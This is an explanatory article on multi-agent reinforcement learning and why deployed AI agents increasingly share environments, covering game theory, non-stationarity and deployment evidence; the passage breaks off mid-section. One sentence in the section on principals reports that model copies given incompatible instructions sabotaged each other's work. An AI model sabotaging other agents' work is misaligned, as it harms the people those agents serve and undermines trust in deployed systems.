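# Multi-agent reinforcement learning and AI safety: systems that share their environment with other agents

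## Agents, environments and what changes when several learn at once

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies agents learning by trial and error in an environment they share with other agents. An agent is any system that chooses actions in pursuit of an objective, such as a warehouse robot, a pricing program, a language model booking a flight, or the person who asked for the flight. The field draws on two older ones, reinforcement learning for methods of learning from reward and game theory for concepts that describe situations where the result of one party's choice depends on what the others choose.

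Most AI safety research is about one system in a passive environment. Researchers train the system, test it, and ask whether it does what its principal (the person or organisation it acts for) wanted. When other agents share the environment, the results of the system's behaviour depend partly on theirs, and they may change their behaviour in response. So a good test result among one set of agents may not hold among another.

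### One agent

A reinforcement learning agent learns from rewards, without being told which action is right. At each time step, it receives a description of its situation, called the state, and picks an action. One step later, it receives a number, called the reward, and enters a new state. Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* illustrates this with a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. The state is the battery level, high or low. The robot can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or (when the battery is low) go back and recharge. Each can earns a reward of 1. If the battery runs out during a search, someone has to rescue the robot, and the reward is −3.

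A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses an action from what it has observed. "Search when the battery is high, recharge when it is low" is a policy. The agent's aim is a high return, which is the sum of its rewards over time, with later rewards usually counting for less:

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a can collected ten steps later counts for about 0.35 of a can collected now. Recharging earns nothing at the time, but it can still be the best action because it makes it possible to collect cans later.

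The standard model of an agent and its environment is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function P(s′|s,a) that gives the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s, and a reward function R(s,a). The model makes two assumptions. The first is the Markov property, which means that the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. Sutton and Barto treat this as a restriction on the state rather than on the world. The state has to include everything about the past that makes a difference to the future, so if an old battery drains faster than a new one, the battery's age belongs in the state. The second assumption is that the environment is stationary, meaning that P and R stay the same over time. If a search drains the battery three times in ten today, it will do so at the same rate next month.

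Under these assumptions the theory is very good. Every MDP has an optimal policy, and the agent can learn it without ever being told P or R. The classic method is Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989. The agent keeps a table of estimates Q(s,a), each one a guess at the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. After every step it moves the relevant entry a fraction α of the way towards what it has just experienced:

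$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl(r + \gamma \max_b Q(s',b) - Q(s,a)\bigr)$$

The table converges to the true values if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and the learning rate α shrinks on a suitable schedule. Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues (2017), in *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments*, stress that this result applies to stationary environments with a single agent.

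### Several agents

If a second can-collecting robot works in the same office, each robot's yield from searching depends on where the other searches, because a can that one picks up is no longer there for the other to find. An MDP has no separate term for the other robot's choice. In *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (1994), Littman called the single-agent view "solipsistic" because other agents can appear in it only as part of the environment, with fixed behaviour.

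A stochastic game models several agents acting in a shared environment. It has a set of agents, a set of states, and a separate set of actions for each agent. At every step all the agents choose at once, and their combined choice is called the joint action. The next state depends on the joint action through the transition function P(s′|s,a₁,…,aₙ), and each agent i has its own reward function Rᵢ(s,a₁,…,aₙ). A stochastic game with only one agent is a Markov decision process (MDP), and one with several agents but a single state is a repeated game, in which the agents play the same game at every step.

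Shapley (1953) defined the stochastic game in *Stochastic Games*. Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, describe it as the first general dynamic model of a game. Littman brought it into machine learning four decades later under the name "Markov games", but only for two players with opposed interests. In *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"*, Littman describes thinking of the Markov game as a generalisation of the MDP, then learning that the game came first. Convergence results for stochastic games date from 1953, and MDPs, the single-agent special case, date from 1957.

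The reward functions determine how the agents' interests relate. In a common-interest setting all agents have the same reward. In a zero-sum setting one agent's gain is exactly the other's loss, as in chess. Everything in between is mixed-motive. For example, two drivers merging into one lane both want to avoid a crash, but each would like to go first. Huh and Mohapatra (2023), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, call roughly the same categories cooperative, adversarial and mixed, and point out that in mixed settings interests can align at one moment and conflict at another. The same machines can be in different settings depending on how they are rewarded. If the office manager rewards both robots for the total number of cans, they are in a common-interest game, but if the manager rewards each robot for its own cans, they are in a mixed-motive one.

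### What counts as doing well

In an MDP the phrase "the best policy" means something on its own. In a game it usually doesn't. Take rock-paper-scissors. Against someone who always plays rock, the best policy is to always play paper, and against someone who has noticed this, always playing paper is a disaster. Game theorists therefore define a best response, which is best only relative to given policies of the co-players (a co-player being any other agent whose actions affect the outcome, whether partner or rival). Write πᵢ for agent i's policy, π₋ᵢ for everyone else's, and Vᵢ for agent i's expected return. Then πᵢ* is a best response to π₋ᵢ if

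$$V_i(\pi_i^*, \pi_{-i}) \ge V_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) \quad \text{for every policy } \pi_i.$$

An agent that faces opponents may also need to act randomly. Littman observes that every MDP has an optimal policy with no randomness, but in rock-paper-scissors a clever opponent can beat any predictable policy every time. The only policy that no opponent can exploit plays each move with probability one third.

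Policies form a Nash equilibrium when each agent's policy is a best response to the others, so no agent can do better by changing its policy alone. Every finite game has at least one Nash equilibrium, provided the players may randomise. Shapley proved that an equilibrium exists in two-player zero-sum stochastic games, and Arlie Fink extended the result in 1964 to any number of players with any rewards. In both results, the equilibrium policies depend only on the current state.

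An equilibrium is stable, which is not the same as good. The standard illustration is the prisoner's dilemma, where two players each choose to cooperate or defect. With a common choice of payoffs it looks like this (the row player's payoff comes first):

| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Agent defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the co-player cooperates, defecting yields 5 and cooperating yields 3. If the co-player defects, defecting yields 1 and cooperating yields 0. Defection is the best response either way, so the only equilibrium of a single round is mutual defection, where each player gets 1 instead of the 3 they would each get from mutual cooperation. Any payoffs in the same order lead to the same result. For repeated play, it is usually also required that taking turns to exploit each other yield less than steady cooperation,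 as it does here, with an average of 2.5 a round against 3.

Equilibria have practical problems too. A game can have several, and the definition gives no way to choose among them. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues also cite a series of experiments in which people did not play the equilibrium. Finding an equilibrium can also be very hard. In *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2022) studied games with no restriction on how the rewards relate. They proved that finding even an approximate equilibrium in which policies depend only on the current state is PPAD-complete. PPAD is a class of search problems whose solutions always exist but may be hard to find. Its most famous member is computing a Nash equilibrium of an ordinary two-player game. Deng and colleagues think a polynomial-time algorithm, one whose running time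 stays manageable as the game grows, is unlikely. After writing several papers on these unrestricted games, Littman was still not sure that anyone can meaningfully solve them.

### Why the environment stops being stationary

Suppose agent i ignores all of this and treats its surroundings as an MDP. What transition probabilities does it experience? It picks its own action aᵢ. The others pick theirs, a₋ᵢ, according to their policies. The next state depends on all of these actions together, so what agent i sees is an average:

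$$P_i(s' \mid s, a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} \pi_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid s)\; P(s' \mid s, a_i, a_{-i})$$

The same averaging applies to its reward. In the sum, P is the rules of the game, and the weights π₋ᵢ are the co-players' policies. When the co-players learn, the weights change, and so Pᵢ changes even though P stays fixed.

Suppose two delivery robots meet at a doorway wide enough for one. If one advances and the other waits, the one that advances gets through. If both advance, neither does. For agent i, the probability that "advance" leads to "through the door" is the probability that the other robot waits. If the other robot waits 80% of the time at first, then learns that advancing works better and waits only 30% of the time, agent i's transition probability drops from 0.8 to 0.3, even though the doorway hasn't changed.

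If the co-players' actions don't affect agent i's transitions or rewards, the average in the formula stays the same however much the weights change. Two robots in separate buildings, for example, can both learn without disturbing each other. Where the actions do matter, Pᵢ can change no more than the weights do. If a partner changes its behaviour one time in a hundred, each of agent i's transition probabilities shifts by at most one percentage point. When co-players learn slowly, agent i's environment therefore changes slowly too, and the agent may well be able to keep up.

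The effect on rewards is easiest to see in the stag hunt, a game with one state and two choices. A player who hunts stag gets a reward of 4 if the partner also hunts stag and 0 if not. A player who hunts hare always gets 3.

| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Agent hunts hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

If the partner joins with probability p, hunting stag is worth 4p on average, so it beats hare, which is worth 3, whenever p is above 0.75. Suppose the partner joins 90% of the time. Stag is then worth 3.6, and the agent correctly learns to hunt it. If the partner's own learning then lowers its rate to 60%, stag is worth only 2.4. Hare is now the agent's best choice, even though the payoff table hasn't changed, and the policy that used to be optimal earns 0.6 less per round than hunting hare would.

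It can get worse if both agents are learning. Once the agent hunts stag less often, its partner's expected payoff from hunting stag falls too, so the partner has good reason to hunt stag even less often. Both can end up hunting only hare, where each earns 3 instead of the 4 they would earn by hunting stag together. Both outcomes are equilibria of the game. Neither agent made a mistake, in the sense that each was always moving towards its best response to what the other was doing at the time.

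Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, put the general point in one line. Write Jᵢ for agent i's expected return, and let the co-players' joint policy move from one learning update k to the next. Then, in general,

$$J_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}^{k}) \neq J_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}^{k+1}).$$

When several agents learn at once, agent i can start to perform differently even if its policy πᵢ and the environment's rules stay the same, because the other agents' policies are changing.

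### Fixed, reactive and learning co-players

How much a co-player complicates learning depends on how it chooses its actions. The easy case is a co-player with a fixed policy that depends only on the current state. The policy may be random, as with a partner who always joins the stag hunt with probability 0.9, because agent i can treat that randomness as part of the environment. Since the co-player's action probabilities in each state never change, agent i faces an MDP, and Hernandez-Leal and colleagues confirm that single-agent learning algorithms are enough.

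A co-player can also follow a fixed rule that reacts to the past. The best-known example is tit-for-tat, which won Robert Axelrod's computer tournament for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Another such rule, Pavlov, cooperates if both players made the same choice in the last round and defects if they made different ones. To an agent with no memory, tit-for-tat looks erratic because it cooperates for a while and then stops, even though its rule never changes. The agent's state is missing information about earlier rounds. The solution, which follows from Sutton and Barto's remark about the Markov property, is to include in the state whatever about the past makes a difference to the future.

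Against tit-for-tat, the agent only needs to remember its own previous action. This gives an MDP with two states, "I cooperated last time" and "I defected last time", which the agent can solve in the ordinary way. With the payoffs above and γ = 0.9, starting from the cooperative state, cooperating forever is worth 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30. Defecting forever earns 5 once and then 1 per round, for a total of 14. Alternating between defection and cooperation earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, for a total of about 26.3. No other fixed rule on these two states does better, so cooperation is the best response. The single-round dilemma disappears because the agent's action now affects what the co-player does next.

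Adding history enlarges the state space. Two players with two actions each can produce four joint actions per round, so remembering the last ten rounds takes 4¹⁰ states, a little over a million. The agent has to visit all of them many times to learn anything reliable. Adding history also works only if the agent can observe whatever the co-player is reacting to.

The hard case is a co-player that is still learning. In principle, it is similar to tit-for-tat, because a learning algorithm is also a rule that turns past experience into a policy, which is how Hernandez-Leal and colleagues define it. Adding the co-player's entire experience, or the current contents of its neural network, to the state could therefore restore an MDP. In practice, this mostly fails. The agent usually can't see inside the co-player, and if it could, a modern network would consist of what Lin and colleagues describe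 as millions of opaque parameters. A learner that keeps changing may also never return to the same internal condition, whereas Q-learning requires visiting every state repeatedly.

The learning is also circular, because the co-player learns from agent i's behaviour, which changes as agent i learns from the co-player. Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues (2019), in *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe two learners playing rock-paper-scissors. One develops a preference for paper, so the other learns to favour scissors, so the first learns to favour something else, and so on with no obvious end. Researchers have responded with methods for predicting co-players, and with methods for influencing what they learn, including in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

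### Which guarantees go, and which stay

If Pᵢ keeps shifting, the convergence theorem for Q-learning no longer applies, because it assumes a fixed environment with one table of true values to converge to. Proofs for other single-agent methods also don't apply if they assume a stationary MDP.

The theorem requires learning rates that shrink, and the stag hunt shows how this can make an agent slower to respond to a change in its partner the longer it has been learning. Suppose the agent estimates the value of stag by averaging all its past stag hunts, which is one of the shrinking learning rates that the theorem permits. After 100 hunts with the reliable partner, its estimate is about 3.6. If the partner's rate then drops to 60%, the agent needs, on average, more than 100 further hunts before its estimate falls below 3 and it switches to hare. After 1,000 hunts with the reliable partner, it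 would need more than 1,000.

A constant learning rate of 0.1 would get the estimate below 3 after about seven hunts, but the theorem does not cover a constant rate, because the estimate never settles. Two no-shows in a row lower it from 3.6 to about 2.9, even if the partner is as reliable as ever. Once the agent switches to hare, it earns 3 regardless of what the partner does, so it can no longer learn anything about the partner from its rewards. If the partner becomes 90% reliable again, the agent will find out only by trying stag while its estimate for stag is still below 3.

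If the co-players are fixed, all of the single-agent theory still holds. For two-player zero-sum games, Littman proposed a replacement for Q-learning called minimax-Q, which learns values for pairs of actions (the agent's and the opponent's) and then picks the policy with the best worst case. He and Csaba Szepesvári later proved that it converges. Minimax-Q avoids the moving-target problem because it doesn't depend on what the opponent is currently doing. This approach doesn't carry over to games with unrestricted rewards, where the co-player's interests aren't simply opposed to the agent's. For those games, Deng and colleagues report an earlier proof that the whole family of value-iteration methods, which repeatedly update estimates of how good each state is, cannot find stationary equilibria.

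Learners may still converge when a proof of convergence no longer applies. Littman wrote that training two Q-learners against each other is "not mathematically justified" and tends to lock up, with both sides ceasing to improve too early, but acknowledged that other researchers had reported amazing success with it. If all the learners settle on strategies that are best responses to one another, they have reached a Nash equilibrium by definition. In the stag hunt, they could reach either the equilibrium worth 4 or the one worth 3, while a single round of the prisoner's dilemma has only one equilibrium, worth 1.

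### Learning together and acting together

Multi-agent training and multi-agent deployment can occur separately. Training is multi-agent when other agents are present, and possibly learning, while the system learns, and deployment is multi-agent when other agents are present while the system is in use. A language model that learned entirely from its own solo attempts at tasks may later negotiate with other companies' models, which is multi-agent deployment without multi-agent training. Developers may also train a robot against a rival designed to create difficult situations, then send the robot to work alone. The non-stationarity problem can arise at either stage. A system that has stopped learning still faces a changing environment if the people around it adapt to its habits, or if another company replaces its own model with a new version.

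Littman's 1994 experiment is an early example of what can happen between the two stages. The game was a two-player version of soccer on a four-by-five grid. Littman trained four policies for a million steps each, two with Q-learning and two with minimax-Q. For each algorithm, one learner trained against an opponent that moved at random, and the other trained against a second learner using the same algorithm. Littman then froze all four policies and tested them.

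All four policies won over 99% of games against a random opponent. Against a simple hand-written program, the minimax policies roughly broke even, winning 48.1% and 53.7%. The Q-learner trained against a random opponent won 26.1%, and the one trained against a learning partner won 76.3%. Littman attributed the 76.3% to luck, because that policy's defence happened to be perfect against that particular program. Littman then trained a new challenger to beat each frozen policy. The minimax policies won 35.0% and 37.5% of those games, and both Q-learners won none.

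| Frozen policy | Random opponent | Hand-written program | Challenger trained to beat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, random practice | 99.4% | 26.1% | 0% |
| Q-learning, learning partner | 99.5% | 76.3% | 0% |
| Minimax-Q, random practice | 99.3% | 48.1% | 35.0% |
| Minimax-Q, learning partner | 99.3% | 53.7% | 37.5% |

The Q-learner that practised with a learning partner came top or joint top in the first two tests, but it did not win a single game against an opponent trained against it. The main reason, as in rock-paper-scissors, is that Q-learning looks for policies without randomness, and in this game every predictable attack has a perfect defence. This was one small game, and the minimax policies fell short as well. A fully converged one should have broken even against any challenger, so a million steps was evidently not enough. Still, the first test alone would not have distinguished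 the four policies.

Critics later asked why Littman froze the policies, since an agent that keeps learning could notice that a challenger was exploiting it and adjust. Littman accepted that the split between training and testing is artificial, but defended the goal of producing an agent that plays well without further learning, as is normal elsewhere in machine learning. A frozen policy gives an adaptive rival all the time it needs to find weaknesses, while an agent that keeps learning after release keeps changing the environment for every other agent.

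## Why deployed systems are expected to meet other agents

The difficulties of learning and acting among other agents matter for AI safety only if deployed systems encounter other agents. They have always encountered people, since chatbots talk with users and driverless taxis share the road with human drivers. Safety researchers make the stronger claim that AI systems will routinely meet other AI systems, including some that work for other people.

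Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, give three reasons to expect this. Technical progress and publicity keep spreading AI into new areas, including financial trading and military strategy. Agents that act on their own and adapt while in use have a competitive advantage over systems that don't adapt or that wait for a person. And the more widely people use such agents, the more often the agents will run into each other. In a footnote they add that software is easy to copy. Put in order, the argument has four premises:

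1. A trained model is cheap to copy.
2. Competition favours agents that act and adapt without waiting for people.
3. These agents work in places they share with others, such as roads, markets, code repositories and the web.
4. What one agent does in such a place changes the results that others get.

If all four hold, an agent acting alone in a passive environment will be the exception. Hammond and colleagues acknowledged that this was a forecast. Groups of advanced agents are more numerous now than in early 2025, when they were still rare and often ran in tightly controlled settings such as automated warehouses.

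### Copying and competition

A trained model is a set of files, so copying it is cheap. The developer pays the high cost of training once and can spread it over millions of running copies, each of which adds only the cost of the computing power it uses.

Even if a model is cheap to copy, its copies meet only if they share an environment. A million copies could each translate a different document without ever affecting one another, so cheap copying alone doesn't show that deployed systems will meet other agents.

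Copies of a system share its faults, whether or not they meet, so a fault in driving software, unlike a human driver's bad habit, can affect many cars at once. In June 2026 Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, reported that its software might let a car enter a closed freeway construction zone and keep driving at speed. The recall letter from the road safety regulator NHTSA, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), gives the potential number of affected driving systems as 3,871.

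The main argument for the second premise is speed. An agent that has to ask a person before each step can work only as fast as the person answers. If two firms sell the same service and only one lets its agents act without approval, that firm can respond sooner and handle more work with the same staff. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) predicts that some institutions will become mixtures of people and AI, and that others will have only agents in them, because agents are faster or cheaper.

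That advantage isn't guaranteed, because an agent that acts without approval also makes mistakes that nobody checked beforehand, and somebody has to bear the consequences. In a 2025 essay for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, Vincent Boulanin, Alexander Blanchard and Diego Lopes da Silva wrote that deploying agents at scale "is not inevitable, but a choice". They urged policymakers to ask whether agents are a good idea at all, especially in sectors such as life sciences and defence. They are right that a government can keep agents out of its own laboratories, but it is much harder for one company to hold back while its rivals deploy them. Even if it does, its rivals' agents will still be present where it does business.

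### Roads, repositories and markets

Waymo had about 4,000 cars in October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). The state regulator's data show 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, 50% more than a year earlier (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

Most of the road users these cars meet are people, and the crash figures suggest how much depends on what those people do. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It estimates that human drivers would have had 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections over the same distance, and 93 with pedestrians. Waymo's cars had 15 and 7. For front-to-rear collisions the gap is much smaller, with 88 injury crashes against an expected 169. The count includes crashes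 that were someone else's fault, so a likely explanation is that a careful car can avoid hitting the vehicle in front of it but can do little about the one behind. (These are the company's own estimates, and they rest on an adjustment for human crashes that nobody reported.)

Waymo's cars also affect each other. When a passenger gets into one car, the others can no longer pick that passenger up, just as a can collected by one robot is no longer available to another in the same office. In the third quarter of 2026, 47.9% of Waymo's miles in California had no rider aboard, up from 41.1% in the previous quarter. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, though the cars may also have been preparing for new service areas or been badly distributed after a pause in freeway driving. If the fleet has outgrown demand, each extra car takes some of its riders from the others.

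AI agents now account for much of the activity on GitHub, a platform where programmers store and share code. To change a shared project, a programmer opens a pull request, a proposed change that the project can accept or reject. GitHub's annual report, *Octoverse* (2026), showed activity on the platform at a new high. According to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), AI agents wrote the first draft of 110 million pull requests in September 2026. That was more than 40% of the total, up from 17% in March.

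People may have edited an agent's first draft afterwards, so the figure probably overstates how much agents do alone. It also doesn't measure how often two agents work on the same code. When two agents change the same lines, their changes conflict, and whichever change is accepted second has to fit code that already includes the first. Even agents on unrelated projects share GitHub's machines. Commits (saved sets of changes) rose sixfold in a year to 7.4 billion a month, and GitHub needed 4 million extra processor cores to cope, according to Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code*.

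Agents on the web are harder to count because search engines and simple scripts also make automated visits, and website operators often can't tell which visits come from agents.

The most informative evidence about markets comes from Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), an experiment in which 69 of the company's employees let copies of its AI model Claude trade their belongings for a week in December 2025. Claude first interviewed each person about what they wanted to buy or sell and at what price, and each person's agent got $100 to spend. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on the company's messaging system without checking back with anyone. One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had. In total, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then handed over the actual goods.

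Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market, in which no goods changed hands. In two of the four versions, each person had a 50% chance of getting a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more on average than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12. One broken folding bike went for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did, with the same owner and the same buyer.

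The other side's model also mattered. Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. Part of that gap may come from differences in what they sold, but a gap is expected under the fourth premise. A seller's earnings can change when buyers switch agents, even if the seller keeps the same one.

The people with weaker agents mostly didn't notice. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, the average fairness rating was 4.06 for Haiku's deals and 4.05 for Opus's. Telling an agent to bargain hard had no statistically significant effect on the chance of a sale, or on prices after Anthropic adjusted for the higher asking prices of the people who gave such instructions.

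This was a friendly market among colleagues, and Anthropic says it isn't how agents should be deployed in the real world. The market shows that agents can trade on behalf of different people with no human in the loop, but it doesn't show how many already do.

### Would one agent do better?

Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) argues that businesses have good reason to put several agents on one job. Its main example is Claude Research, in which one copy of Claude splits up a research question and hands the parts to other copies. On Anthropic's internal research test, this setup outperformed a single Claude Opus 4 by 90.2%. Working in parallel also cut the time for complex queries by up to 90%. Splitting the work saves memory too, because a model that does five unrelated subtasks in a row still has its notes on the first four in memory when it reaches the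 fifth.

However, the group used 3.75 times as many tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) as the single agent, so its performance per token was only about half as good. Epoch AI agrees that much of the gain comes from using more tokens, but argues that a single model couldn't have used them well because models handle very long contexts poorly. It also argues that customers will pay for the extra tokens when the work is valuable enough, with coding as the obvious case. Epoch AI believes that most economically relevant tasks split into parts that need little shared context, but it calls the fraction an open problem.

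On this basis, Epoch AI predicted in August 2025 that multi-agent systems would become nearly ubiquitous. Developers at the time wrote detailed instructions that fixed each helper's role and sometimes the number of helpers. Epoch AI expected that over the following one to two years, models would instead learn in training when to start new copies and how to divide the work among them.

Researchers who hold the amount of computation equal find much smaller benefits. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks. In the first kind, the agents worked separately and a program combined their results. In the second, one agent directed the rest. In the third, the agents talked among themselves, and the fourth combined direction and discussion. The study covered 260 combinations of model, team and task.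 The table gives the single agent's average success rate and the performance of the most and least successful kinds of team relative to it.

| Task | One agent | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web browsing | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Workplace tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Software engineering | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
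| Planning in a crafting game | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents, since one can read the news while another reads company filings and a third looks at the effect on operations. The crafting game does not divide so easily. A single agent made a stone wall in three steps, by looking up the recipe, placing the stone and crafting the wall. A team gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to a second and the crafting to a third, but only the crafting needed doing, since the lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory. The team used up its budget on messages instead. Over all six sets of tasks, the average team did 0.3% worse than a single agent.

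Kim and colleagues also estimate that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. The table supports this only loosely. One kind of team helped a little on workplace tasks, where a single agent already succeeded 62.9% of the time, and teams barely helped on command-line tasks, where it succeeded 34.4% of the time. If the rule is even roughly right, it counts against Epoch AI's forecast, because better models will pass 45% on more tasks. But people also give better models longer and harder jobs, which could keep success rates down. The models tested, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025 or earlier, so the study can't show which effect has been stronger since.

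There is also a theoretical reason to expect a single agent to win at equal cost. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, write Y for the correct answer, C for everything in the single agent's context, and M for the messages that the members of a team pass to each other. The team produces M from C, so M can't contain more information about the answer than C does:

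$$I(Y;C) \ge I(Y;M)$$

I stands for mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The inequality is a standard result of information theory, and it limits how well the team can do. If some rule gets good answers from the messages, an agent that has C can write the same messages to itself and apply the same rule, so it can do at least as well. A team member who has only the messages can't always do as well as an agent that has C, because a summary may leave out a fact needed for the answer.

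This result holds for the best possible use of the information, which real models don't achieve. If a long or cluttered context makes a model overlook things, a team whose members each handle a short, clean part may beat a single agent. Tran and Kiela tested four models on questions that require combining several facts. With 500 tokens for reasoning, the single agent got 39.0% right on average, and the best team, two copies debating, got 38.0%. With only 100 tokens, the debaters led by 37.0% to 29.0%, but Tran and Kiela note that this is too few for any useful reasoning. At every larger budget, a single agent was either the best system or statistically tied with it.

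One agent can even replace a whole team. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) describes how to turn a group of specialist agents into a single agent that selects from a library of skills instead of communicating with other agents. The single agent performed nearly as well as the team, with far fewer tokens and less delay. Once the library grew past a certain size, the agent got worse at picking the right skill, especially when several skills were similar. Sorting the skills into a hierarchy reduced the problem.

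All this is a good reason to doubt that a company will always want a team of agents, but it has very little bearing on agents that work for different companies. Tran and Kiela's inequality assumes that one agent can have all of C, and in Project Deal none did. The seller's agent knew what its owner hoped to get, and the buyer's agent didn't. A single planner with both sides' information might well have found better trades using fewer tokens, but the buyer and seller would both have had to be happy to tell it everything and let it set the price.

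### Agents as tools, and agents kept apart

Another objection is that in most groups of agents today, the agents use each other as tools. One agent sends another a well-defined request and gets a result back, as it would with a search engine or a calculator. Anthropic's researchers wrote in August 2026 that true multi-agent systems "are still in their infancy". They found that agents work together efficiently in this way but struggle when they have to treat each other as long-lived peers with their own goals. If the other agent's behaviour is fixed and depends only on the request, single-agent theory is enough.

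The comparison with tools fits Claude Research, where the helpers look things up and report back without changing anything else. It fits Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, less well. Copies of Claude Code can edit the same repository, so one copy's changes may break what another is building. Programmers can get around this by giving each copy its own version of the project or its own files to edit, but Epoch AI expects the same problem with shared spreadsheets and design documents. The comparison also depends on the caller being in charge, and a buyer's agent can't dictate a price to a seller's agent.

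Developers can also keep their agents apart, and sometimes they lose little by doing so. Anthropic compared two ways of searching open-source software for security flaws. In one, independent copies of a model each searched an assigned part of the code. In the other, 45 copies shared a forum and chose for themselves where to look. The independent copies found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens, or about 3 per million, and the group found 266 using 27 million, or about 10 per million. Roughly half of the group's finds lay outside the core directories where the independent copies were told to look. Within those directories, Anthropic judged the two methods comparable. Much of the group's lead therefore came from where it searched, and a developer could let isolated copies search more widely too.

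Isolation can fail, as it did in the incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing site Hugging Face. *When Models Identify as a Swarm* later analyzed the message board that the agents shared. The bigger problem is that operators can isolate only their own agents, and only in places they control. A warehouse owner can keep out pedestrians and other companies' robots, but Waymo can't clear the streets of San Francisco, and a trading agent can't trade without other traders.

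### Whose agents they are

The objections are strongest when all the agents are copies that serve one principal. That principal can give them the same objective, test them together, limit their contact, and go back to a single agent if the team does badly. The copies can still interfere with each other, as when two Claude Code instances edit the same file, but the principal has the authority and incentive to fix it. Whether such teams become normal is largely an engineering question, and the answer so far varies a lot by task.

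Agents that serve different principals can come into conflict even if they are copies of the same model. Every agent in Project Deal was a Claude model, but they haggled because each was bargaining for a different person. When Anthropic gave copies of a model incompatible instructions, they began to sabotage each other's work.

There is little evidence on how often this happens outside experiments. GitHub's figures don't show whose agents are working on the same code, and Waymo's cars all belong to one fleet. Epoch AI was mostly writing about agents with the same provider or the same user, and it called the longer-run prospect of competing agents substantially more uncertain. The Cooperative AI Foundation published the warning from Hammond and colleagues and paid for SIPRI's, so the two are less independent than they look. For now, the expectation that rival agents will meet routinely rests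 more on the four premises than on any direct count.

Developers mostly test their systems in isolation. Boulanin, Blanchard and Lopes da Silva pointed out in 2025 that no framework required AI companies to test how their agents behave with other companies' agents, or gave them a way to do so. They proposed secure, neutral test environments where models from different providers could interact before they encounter each other in deployment.

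## When to model another agent and when to treat it as an obstacle

A driverless car changing lanes needs to predict what the driver in the next lane will do. In obstacle treatment, the car predicts the other vehicle's path and plans a route around it. The prediction may be very accurate, but it doesn't depend on what the driverless car does. In agent modelling, the car represents the driver's policy, goals, beliefs or learning, and can use this to predict how the driver will respond to it. Modelling needs more data and computation, and a bad model can do harm, so it isn't always the better choice.

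### A lane merge

Suppose the car can stay in its lane, which is worth 0, or start edging into the next one. If the driver there yields, the car completes the merge and earns a reward of 10. If not, the car has to abort, and the reward is −20. (These numbers are invented.) If the driver yields with probability p, edging in is worth, on average,

$$10p - 20(1-p) = 30p - 20,$$

which is positive only if p is above 2/3.

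It is difficult to know which value to use for p, the probability that a driver leaves a gap. Suppose drivers leave a gap 30% of the time when nobody is trying to merge, and 80% of the time when a car edges towards them. If the car treats the drivers as obstacles, it uses p = 0.3, calculates that edging in is worth −11, and stays where it is. But the car only needs the gap if it edges in, so the correct probability is 0.8 and the correct value is +4. Watching more traffic from its own lane won't correct the error, because 30% is already an accurate estimate of what drivers do when the car stays put.

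Modeling other drivers can be worse than treating them as obstacles if the model is wrong. If the car moves to a city where drivers yield to a merging car only half the time, but its model still predicts 80%, it keeps edging in and loses 5 per attempt on average. A car that treats drivers as obstacles stays in its lane and loses nothing.

### From ignoring a co-player to learning a model

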